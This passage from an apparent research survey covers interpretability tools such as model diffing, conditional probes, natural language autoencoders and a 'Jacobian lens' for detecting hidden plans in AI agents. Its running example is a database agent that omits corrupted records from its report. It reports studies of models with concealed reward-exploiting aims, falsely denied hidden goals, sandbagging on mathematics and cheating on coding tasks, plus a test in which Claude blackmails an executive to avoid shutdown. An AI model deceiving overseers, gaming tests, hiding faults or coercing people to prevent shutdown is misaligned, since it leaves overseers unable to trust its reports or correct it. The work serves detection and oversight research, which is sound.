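A limit on how many features can be active creates the opposite risk. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), shared features fill most of the limited slots and crowd out the few that fine-tuning introduced, so its method models the difference explicitly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) similarly argues for training sparse autoencoders directly on the differences to find hidden triggers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead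 reserve some features for each model. In simulated data, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but also produced more false positives.

Fine-tuning may also leave the features unchanged and alter only when the model uses them. Minder and colleagues say that their crosscoder can't distinguish this from learning a new concept. The distinction matters for the database agent, because any capable model already understands what it means to leave something out of a report. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) handles this case better. It applies the same sparse autoencoder to both models and ranks the features by how much their activity has changed, so an old concept that the model now uses more often can rise to the top.

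*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) takes a much simpler approach than these methods, using another language model to compare the two models' outputs. On a version of Qwen with emergent misalignment, both this approach and a feature-based one identified the harmful advice. Output comparison will probably do worse on behavior that rarely appears in ordinary answers, which is where activation differences are most useful.

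### Habits that both models have

Subtracting one model's activations from another's cancels any disposition the two models share equally, however strong it is. Suppose a model's tendency to hide faults has a strength of 5 after pretraining, 1 after chat training, and 5 again after training as a coding agent.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Agent minus chat model | +4 |
| Agent minus pretrained model | 0 |
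| Chat model minus pretrained model | −4 |

An investigator who compares the agent only with the pretrained model won't detect the habit, even though it is at full strength. Comparing the agent with the chat model reveals most of the habit, but the difference may look like the loss of a safeguard.

Something like this pattern may occur in practice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measured how likely three versions of a model were to produce a harmful answer. The pretrained and misaligned versions both gave it a fairly high probability, while the version trained to follow instructions suppressed it. The paper concludes that narrow fine-tuning had eroded the model's alignment rather than taught it new misbehaviour. But other results suggest that reversion doesn't fully explain the misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored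 12 and 14 points lower on harmlessness than the pretrained model on two questions, on a scale up to 100, though the scores varied a lot between answers.

Choosing an unrelated model as the reference helps only if that model lacks the habit. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen and found features for American exceptionalism in Llama and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Their method did not require one model to be derived from the other. But both were trained on large amounts of human writing, which contains many reports that omit bad news, so a tendency to omit it could still cancel out in the comparison.

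### Whether worrying habits begin in fine-tuning

People who use model diffing generally assume that the problems they care about arise in fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues state this directly, citing hidden objectives and flattery of users as examples. The assumption is reasonable because fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an agent that pursues tasks, and Minder and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward deception. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) also notes that even seemingly harmless fine-tuning data can unintentionally make a model less aligned.

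Pretraining still affects what fine-tuning can produce. Minder and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this influence in a small artificial setting with fully controlled data. When pretraining included more examples of misaligned behaviour, misalignment from later narrow fine-tuning spread further to other areas. The ratio of this spread to the misalignment's strength on the original task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

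An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how the assumption can mislead an investigation. They studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents in its pretraining data, and fine-tuning then taught it to exploit most of them and conceal this. Investigating agents with access to all the training data mostly searched the fine-tuning data. Agents with only the pretraining data did better because they found the documents almost immediately. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could also identify the aim without any training data or a second model for comparison, which suggests that reading an activation itself, instead of a difference between activations, can avoid the need to choose a reference.

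The assumption therefore seems reasonable for the decision to act on a harmful idea, but less reasonable for the idea itself. An investigator could compare the database agent with both its chat model and its pretrained model, and also read the agent's activations without subtracting anything.

Investigators can also move the reference further back. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trains crosscoders on snapshots from different stages of pretraining to follow features as they emerge. A habit that predates fine-tuning can then have an onset at some point in pretraining, rather than at some token in a run. A model with random initial weights has no habits to subtract, so a series of snapshots that goes back to the start leaves nothing out in principle. But someone must have kept the snapshots, and outside investigators rarely have access to them for commercial models.

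## Probes that count only what a representation adds to the text

Outsiders seldom get an earlier version of a commercial model, but they often have the transcript of a run, which can also serve as a reference. Suppose an investigator trains a probe on the database agent's activations to detect a plan to omit faults, and the probe is right 95% of the time. If the agent had written "I'll leave this out" in its reasoning at step 2, anyone who read the log could do as well, so the probe's accuracy alone would not show that it had found anything beyond what the text already reveals.

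### How much the wording gives away

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to sort questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from recalling facts to creating something new. The probes were 90% accurate, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. A classifier given only which words each question contained reached 73%, presumably because verbs such as "list" and "design" tend to mark particular levels. This classifier therefore achieved about three quarters of the probes' improvement over chance without using the model.

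Researchers can make the comparison more informative by choosing texts with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) classified queries along three axes by the capabilities they require, and included 220 queries with deceptive surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three axes right for 60% of these, compared with 36–39% for three classifiers that used only the text. The activations evidently contained information that those classifiers missed, although all three classifiers were simple.

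### Information that a limited reader can use

Information theory can measure what a probe adds. Let Y be the property of interest, such as whether the agent plans to omit a fault. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y|R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation R, so R carries H(Y) − H(Y|R) bits about Y.

This measure is useless for the purpose because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. A model computes its activations from the text, and no computation can create information about Y that its input lacked, so by this standard activations can never contain more information about Y than the text does. An encrypted message would likewise count as just as informative as the original. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages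 that are encrypted but still have high mutual information with an opponent's plans.

The paper therefore limits the reader to a family V of functions, such as all linear probes. Each function f turns R into a probability for every possible value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best function in the family:

H_V(Y|R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](Y)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary entropy. With a smaller family, computation can make more information usable without adding new information. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the example that learning from embeddings is easier than learning from short word sequences. Similarly, if an agent works out over several steps that its script corrupts old records, a linear probe may be able to read that conclusion from the agent's representations, while a linear classifier on the words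 of the log would find nothing.

### Giving the baseline to the probe

The common way to discount the input was to train one probe on the activation R and another on a baseline B, then subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021) that this penalises R for lacking information that B already provides. For example, suppose 90% of words can only be one part of speech, and R marks the part of speech only for the other 10%. A probe on R would do worse than a probe on the word itself, so the difference would be negative, even though R supplies the information that the word lacks.

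They instead train one probe on B alone and one on B and R together:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

Their baseline was the word embedding, the vector a model assigns to a word before taking context into account, and all their probes were linear. They tested two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. With the old method, ELMo's second contextual layer appeared to hold noticeably less information about parts of speech than its first, scoring 0.16 bits above the baseline compared with 0.20. With conditional probing, the scores were 0.20 and 0.22, respectively.

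Measured by a plain difference of scores, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in RoBERTa's later layers. Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the embedding instead and found that only the information already available from the embedding faded, while the information the model derived from context lasted much longer. Conditioning did not change the pattern for sentiment or the names of people and places.

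### A copy and a combination, in bits

Conditioning can also hide information. Suppose a client's prompt tells the agent either to hide faults (B = 1) or to report them (B = 0), each half of the time. Let Y be which instruction the agent received, and let R be a copy of it in the activations. Then

H(Y) − H(Y|R) = 1 − 0 = 1

H(Y|B) − H(Y|B, R) = 0 − 0 = 0

R carries the full bit of information about Y, but its conditional score is zero because the text already determines Y. The score would still be zero if the agent used R when writing its report and never attended to the prompt again. Leave-one-out attribution gives zero credit to duplicated instructions for the same reason.

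The opposite happens when the text and the activation have to be combined. Suppose a model has one of two hidden goals, and in the transcript it denies having one of them. Let B be the goal it denies, R the goal it has, and Y = 1 if the denial is honest, which is the case exactly when B and R differ. Logicians call this the exclusive-or of B and R. If two independent coin flips determine B and R, then knowing only the model's goal does not help to tell whether it is lying:

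H(Y) − H(Y|R) = 1 − 1 = 0

H(Y|B) − H(Y|B, R) = 1 − 0 = 1

An ordinary probe on R would find nothing here, while a conditional probe could find the whole bit. The conditional probe would have to be nonlinear, so Hewitt and colleagues' family of probes would miss the bit.

| Case | Bits from R alone | Bits from B alone | Bits R adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R copies B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or, flexible probe | 0 | 0 | 1 |
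| Exclusive-or, linear probe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A conditional score of zero therefore means that this kind of probe gains nothing from R beyond the baseline. The model may still represent the property and use it. A positive score doesn't show that the model uses the property. Finding out whether it does requires a causal test, such as removing the probe's direction or patching in R from a run with the opposite instruction while keeping the prompt the same. If the agent then reports the faults it was told to hide, it was using R.

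### Floors and ceilings

Even a positive score is hard to judge without a scale. A gain of 0.3 bits is impressive if the text leaves only 0.35 bits unexplained, and modest if it leaves 2. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is what a declared set of simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom and calculates the share of it that the probe recovers:

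U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores are shares of variance explained, or accuracies when the property is a category.

Garg first tried this on small transformers trained to pool the results of several studies, as a medical meta-analysis does. The correct weights depend on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the model has to infer. A probe for the total weight explained 64% of the variance on familiar data, but only 40% on new data in which sampling noise dominated. The score fell because there was less to recover from the new data, not because the representation had broken down. The ceiling dropped from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the headroom on the familiar data and 82% on the new data. A conditional score would have been misleading here, because it fell by about half, from 0.58 to 0.31, in a version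 of the test with only linear probes.

Garg then calculated floors for well-known claims about what language models represent.

| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board as own, opponent's or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
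| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on comparisons of numbers | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education and social status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The floor for places comes from the spelling of their names, which is surprisingly informative. Probe results for world locations are still well above this floor, but those for New York are not, so the New York results don't show whether the model has a map of the city or only clues such as borough names. In the board game Othello, each move can flip the opponent's discs, and Garg's floor accounts for who placed each disc but ignores the flips. The model evidently computes the flips, and a linear probe can read them when the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is.

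The last row is close to the case in which R copies B. Researchers had language models generate these conversations by playing users with particular attributes, so the wording revealed the attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model represents its user. The same problem arises when an agent writes its plan into its reasoning. The text alone then predicts the plan almost perfectly, so even a perfect detector may show no gain over it.

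The floors for the language models come from simple classifiers that learn only from the probe's own training data, so a better model given the same text could raise them. Garg also set most of the ceilings to 1 because there was no way to estimate them. The percentages for these models are therefore approximate, and Garg suggests comparing the raw scores with the floor when the headroom is small.

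### New to one reader, old to another

Every conditional score would be zero for an ideal reader who has the model and its complete input. Scores are above zero only because real readers are limited or because the baseline leaves out part of the input, such as a hidden system prompt. A better text reader can therefore lower the score of the same activation without any change in the model.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) show in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* how much the reader matters. They looked for attributes of a text that would help a model predict the next word but that an assistant probably never learns to report. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book written between 1700 and 1920, and the first language of students writing in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the attribute.

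Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then had to name each attribute after reading either the document or only descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the document. The researchers worded the question in 32 ways, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Its activations seem to hold conclusions about the document's author that it can't produce when asked. Alternatively, the describer may have contributed some of the reasoning, since its early training used examples written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

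Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, as Bazzani and Mossing also found. The descriptions gave Qwen a lot of new information as the reader but could add much less for Opus, though the comparison didn't test Opus on the text and the descriptions together. The researchers therefore advise choosing new attributes for each model studied, ones that it can't reliably report.

A monitor weaker than the agent can learn things from the agent's activations that it would never have inferred from the log. By this measure, the same activations may appear worthless to a monitor as strong as the agent, even though they contain just as much information about the agent.

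### Whether descriptions convey more than the input

Text-only baselines have shown that some methods received credit they hadn't earned. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods in which one language model answers questions about another's activations. The paper calls information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The questions came from earlier evaluations of such methods and asked for facts such as a country's currency.

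With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method, which trains the answering model and gives it the activations at every position, scored 0.64 on average. Llama also scored 0.64 when it read the input text instead of the activations. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better, at 0.68 compared with 0.61. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text matched the better method, or came within 0.08 of it, on all six kinds of question. The answering model may therefore have been recovering the input and drawing on its own general knowledge.

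To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained the target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. Neither method recovered any of these facts until the answering model was also trained on the same kind of biographies, after which both could recover some. But when only the answering model was trained on them, it still produced the invented facts 12–50% of the time when it was supposed to be describing the target model. Guessing may account for part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The equivalent error for the database agent would be a description that attributes a plan to the agent because the describer assigns such a plan a high probability.

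Later methods do convey some information that is missing from the text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations, using about a million varied examples. They then asked the oracle about models that each had a secret word, using prompts that never contained the word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This result may differ from Li and colleagues' because the secrets were ordinary words, such as "gold" and "moon", that were already in the oracle's vocabulary.

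Explaining ordinary behaviour is a different task, and activations have so far added little to it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

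Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict which of these edits would change Gemma's behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools it could also use to read Gemma's activations. Its scores are below, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Evidence available to the predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |
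| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |

GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of them. To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Looser hints appeared for 47% of the edits that had an effect and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction improved the score by only 0.001, so nearly all the useful information in them was already in the transcript.

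The researchers also revisited Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case of Claude unexpectedly answering in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The true cause, mismatched training data, was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Claude Opus 4.5. The autoencoder's descriptions could still have helped investigators choose among the guesses, which Karvonen and colleagues consider the more important skill.

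In Garg's terms, this experiment has a high floor and an unknown ceiling. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so it is unclear how much the tools could have improved on the transcript. The test also favours the transcript, because an edit to the prompt can only reveal causes that are in the prompt. It would miss a plan that the agent formed and never wrote down. Karvonen and colleagues see their result as a warning for such cases too, since a tool that fails where its answers can be checked is hard to trust where they can't. The warning seems fair for the three tools but applies less to activations in general. The researchers excluded patching and other edits to the model's internal states, because these come close to running the experiment itself.

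Bazzani and Mossing obtained a similar result with misleading hints. They gave Qwen thirty multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong option. When Qwen chose the marked option, a judge read a description of the activation at the last mark and estimated whether the hint had caused the choice. The researchers checked this estimate against Qwen's answer to the same question without the hint. After an early stage, neither longer training nor improvements to the autoencoder raised the judge's score much. The researchers suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. If so, an investigator might read a plan from the agent's activations at step 43 and still not know whether the report would have been different without that plan.

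### What a monitor needs

Some properties can't be read from the transcript at all. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models denied the same goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. Their transcripts, with the reasoning removed, had the same structure, yet a probe distinguished their denials with a score of 0.995. This resembles the exclusive-or example, except that the activations appear to reflect both the goal under discussion and the model's own goal, so the probe did not need the text as a separate input.

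The probes did less well on some of the other models. They scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer evidence that this model may not have believed it had the goal in that context. When the models were asked if they had been truthful, the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well as the probes, with a median of 0.913 compared with 0.908. A probe was therefore not always needed to recover the information missing from the transcript.

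Hollinsworth and colleagues note that other comparisons between probes and monitors that read text have had mixed results. Such comparisons are necessary when someone claims to have learned something from a model's activations. Without them, Li and colleagues' answering model would have appeared to read geographical facts from the activations when it was drawing on its own stored knowledge.

A monitor, by contrast, has to detect whether the agent is hiding something, even if another source would reveal the same thing. In the example where R copies B, an alarm that reads R is right every time despite its conditional score of zero. It would also keep working if the text disappeared, for instance because the agent stopped writing down its reasoning or the log omitted the prompt. It may also be much cheaper, since Hollinsworth and colleagues put the cost of a text monitor orders of magnitude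 above that of a probe. Someone choosing a monitor therefore needs the probe's full score, and should treat the text-only score as separate information about how much the two sources overlap.

The amount of overlap depends on which text serves as the baseline. Garg recommends trying a series of increasingly rich baselines. For the database agent, they could be the final report, the last few steps, the full log of actions, and the log together with the agent's written reasoning. If the agent stated its plan only in its reasoning at step 2, a probe that detects the plan at step 43 could get credit against the first three baselines but not the fourth. If the agent never wrote the plan down, the probe could get credit against all four, unless the text reader can infer the plan.

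## How a language model keeps early information and when it becomes readable

A probe that detects the database agent's plan at steps 2 and 43 may find nothing at step 20. The model may still have the plan then, because language models can keep information in several ways, some of which leave nothing to read at the token currently being processed. How the model keeps the plan affects what an investigator can find during the forty steps in between.

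### Carried, stored or recomputed

The model might carry the plan in the residual stream at every token from step 2 to step 43. The residual stream starts afresh at each token, so attention would have to fetch the plan every time, either from step 2 or from a more recent copy. Someone reading levels would find the plan at any of these tokens, but someone reading increments would find it only at step 2.

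Alternatively, the model might leave the plan in the activations at step 2, and so in the attention cache, until the report requires it. The activation at step 20 would not contain the plan, so reading either levels or increments there would miss it. At step 43 the plan would appear both in the level and in a comparison with step 42, but a method that predicts activations from all earlier ones could still match it to step 2 and count it as old.

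The model might instead recompute the plan. At step 2 it would notice the corrupted records but decide nothing. While writing the report, it would look back at the test output and first decide then to leave the fault out. Strictly speaking, such an agent has no early-set intent, since the only thing to remove at step 2 is its knowledge of the fault. But if the model reaches the same conclusion whenever it writes a report, its behaviour looks the same from outside.

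| What the model does with the plan | Level at step 20 | Change from step 19 to 20 | Change from step 42 to 43 | Activations at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries it | Plan | Nothing | Nothing | Plan |
| Stores it | Nothing | Nothing | Plan | Plan |
| Recomputes it | Nothing | Nothing | Plan | Knowledge of the fault |

A binary search for when a plan began fails if the model stores the plan before it becomes readable. The investigator would find no plan at the midpoint, search the later half, and end at step 43, as though the plan had begun there.

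Two edits could distinguish these cases. The first removes the plan from the activations at step 2 and leaves the text unchanged. If the corrupted records then appear in the report, the model had carried or stored the plan. The second edit leaves the plan in place but stops the report's tokens from attending to the few positions at step 2 that hold it. If the agent still omits the records, later copies of the plan must exist, so the model had carried it. The report's tokens must still be able to attend to the test output, or the agent will omit the records simply because it lacks the information.

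### Objects moved between boxes

Evidence from a simple task favours storing. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave language models short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, describes changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". A model that carried the state of the boxes forward would represent, at the last word, where every object was.

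The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activation at that last word. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in, and its accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question, and its accuracy reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5. Probes could also predict which objects were mentioned in the text, so the activation contained some general information about the objects, but not sorted by box.

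The researchers also could not recover a box's new contents from the phrase that changed them. They conclude that the model leaves the facts where they appeared in the text and combines the relevant ones once it reads the question. A plan about the report is similar to a box's contents before the question, because the database agent does not need the plan while it renames fields.

To handle a removal, the model has to leave something out of its answer. When it reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marks the word "jar". Tang and colleagues could read this mark within that phrase but not in the phrases that followed, yet erasing it within that phrase brought the jar back into the answer. A mark at a single word can therefore keep an object out of a later answer without being readable in between. This is about the closest experimental match to the database agent's plan, although here the text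 openly asks for the removal.

A failed linear probe does not prove that information is absent. The model could encode the boxes in a form that no weighted sum can recover, as in the exclusive-or example. Or the researchers could have chosen the wrong labels. For example, someone who probes an Othello model only for black and white discs could wrongly conclude that it does not keep track of the board. Tang and colleagues tried other positions near the end of the text, but the last word gave the best results.

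The models' mistakes are better evidence than the failed probes that the models don't use an accurate, up-to-date record of all seven boxes. A model that used one would not make these mistakes, however it encoded the record. Erasing the mark worked at the object's name but not at the box number, although probes could read it at both. The researchers therefore predicted that an instruction to remove an object from one box would make the model omit it from another. When the hat was in Box 3 and the instruction was to remove it from Box 0, CodeLlama left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark brought the object back in 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively.

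Larger models may track objects better. When a text described removing an object and later putting it into a different box, CodeLlama wrongly left the object out 62% of the time and Llama only 1%. Both are far weaker than today's leading models.

A model may also handle an agent's goals differently from objects in boxes. The overall task is relevant at every step, so it is useful to retrieve each time, and Sen Sharma and colleagues' coding model seems to return repeatedly to the task description. But a plan to leave something out of the report is relevant only when the agent writes the report, so it is among the plans that are least useful to carry through the earlier steps.

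### Rhymes planned one line ahead

When a model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it may choose the final word before it begins the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They then used their natural language autoencoder to describe the activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although Claude had not written any of the second line at that point.

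To test whether Claude was using this plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited version, then added the difference between them to Claude's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

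Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where 14 open models hold such plans. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the last word of the first line and, in larger models, at the line break, but much less well at the tokens after the line break. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the models were doing something specific to rhyme.

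The researchers then copied activations from a run with a different rhyme and counted how often the new line ended in that rhyme. These are the results for the largest model in each family, with activations replaced at every layer at one position.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

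Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models that relied on rhyme information stored at the line break. Five attention heads were mainly responsible for moving it there, although replacing any one of them alone had no measurable effect. The other models used the rhyme word itself when they needed the rhyme, even where a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. They seem to recompute the rhyme from the text and make little use of the readable copy.

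Replacing the activation at any single token after the line break did not change the rhymes in any model. The models may not carry the rhyme from word to word, or they may hold several copies of it, so that replacing one isn't enough. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

*What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning even in the smallest models it tested, both in rhymes and in answers to questions. It could change the plans by adding an average difference between activations. But Hanna and Ameisen's finding that even large models rarely plan far ahead still applies, and all these plans concern only a line or an answer.

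### Where a secret word is readable

Some information comes from training, so it doesn't first appear at any point in the text, but it is still easier to read at some positions than at others. Bazzani and Mossing applied natural language autoencoders to versions of Qwen3-8B that had learned to keep a secret word. The word appeared far more often in descriptions from the start of the assistant's turn than in those from anywhere else. Since the secret is in the weights, the model presumably computes it afresh when it is about to respond.

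The position matters because describing every token of a long run is expensive. One way to save money is to average the activations in a window of w tokens and describe the average. Suppose a feature has strength s at a single position, and unrelated content varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of σ. After averaging, the feature has strength s/w and the unrelated content has a standard deviation of σ/√w, so the ratio of signal to noise is

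(s/w) / (σ/√w) = (s/σ) / √w

For a feature present throughout the window, the ratio is instead (s/σ) × √w. Averaging over 16 tokens therefore divides the ratio by four for a feature found at one position and multiplies it by four for a constant one.

Bazzani and Mossing found both patterns. Recovery of the secret words fell steadily as the window grew. In another test, they gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the invention, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond the passage. The gist of a text also seems to be spread across its tokens. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked a model to imagine scenes from captions. The average over the tokens it wrote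 captured the similarities between the scenes better than any single token did.

An investigator who can take only a few readings per step should therefore take one at the start of each agent turn rather than at random. The layer also matters, since for six of the secret words, including "snow" and "moon", an early layer was more revealing than the layer on which Bazzani and Mossing had trained their autoencoder. The fabrication result is less helpful for finding a plan in advance, because its activations come from the passage where the model was already making things up.

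### The Jacobian lens

A much cheaper tool gives a list of words for each activation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words would become more likely, at this token or later in the text, if the activation changed slightly. The answer for a single text depends on what the model happens to be doing, so they average over a thousand texts. For layer ℓ, the average is the matrix

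J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation after the last layer at token t or any later one. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's own final step gives a score for every word. Because the average includes later tokens, the top words can be ones that the model is not about to say.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, "spider" ranks high, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. Swapping also works on planned rhymes. At the start of a couplet's second line, the lens showed "fight" as the planned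 rhyme. Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan also influenced the word before the rhyme.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this set of unspoken words to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. About 25 of the word directions were active at a typical position in the middle layers, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. When the researchers removed the ten strongest directions at each position, Claude could still classify text and recall simple facts, but it lost most of its ability to answer questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step.

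### How far to trust the lens

Exchanging the direction for "spider" took effect earlier than exchanging the answer itself, by about 17% of the model's layers. This supports the claim that Claude works out the animal first and then counts its legs. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer 8, exchanging it would change the answer directly, without any intermediate reasoning, and both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

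Another result is harder to interpret. In a test scenario, Claude finds out that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". They take this as evidence that Claude had been holding back because it silently recognized the test. But after the edit, Claude also wrote that it was being tested in only 3% of runs, down from 71%. A model's later reasoning draws on what it has already written, so some of the increase in blackmail may have come from Claude no longer writing that it was being tested.

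The lens is also limited as a monitor because it can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. A plan to leave corrupted records out of a report might appear as "hide" and "records", or as nothing recognisable. The lens lists words without showing how they relate, so "hide" could refer to something the agent plans to do or something it has read about. The words are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The method finds directions by their effect on the model's output, so it is bound to favour information that the model can put into words.

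Information can also affect behaviour without appearing in the list. When Claude continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage. The model had evidently been tracking the length all along. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might likewise fail to appear in the lens, and they do not claim that monitoring the lens would be enough.

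### Goals that are not in current use

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much the workspace holds by having Claude read lists of 80 unrelated words. At any comma, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far, and this number did not grow as the list went on. When a list of colours followed a list of animals, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words. If an agent's plans behave like these words, the plan to omit the corrupted records would also disappear soon after step 2, when the agent turned to other work.

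Gurnee and colleagues note that a language model can use attention to retrieve anything it computed earlier, so the workspace does not have to keep anything. They compare this to a theory of human memory in which temporary changes in synapses store an item without neurons firing continuously.

One of their experiments supports this more directly. The researchers inserted a concept, such as lightning, into Claude's activations while it was reading the user's message, then asked whether it had noticed an implanted thought. Claude usually named the concept when it got to the answer, but the insertion did not make it use the word earlier in its reply. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that most strongly relay such concepts between tokens reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. Early information can thus remain at the position where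 it appeared and affect the output only when it is needed, although here the gap was a few dozen tokens at most and the researchers had inserted the information themselves.

A model may also change the format of information when retrieving it. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models represent the same fact about a person differently depending on whether the text is discussing that person now or did so earlier. The models could use only the current version to answer questions. A probe trained on plans in active use might therefore miss the same plan when the model holds it in the background.

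Goals from training differ again, in that they can be readable even when irrelevant, or only on a relevant kind of task. The researchers examined a model trained to please the systems that score its answers and to conceal this aim. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared only on coding prompts. As with secret words, narrow training may have made these goals unusually easy to read.

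### Decisions made before the reasoning

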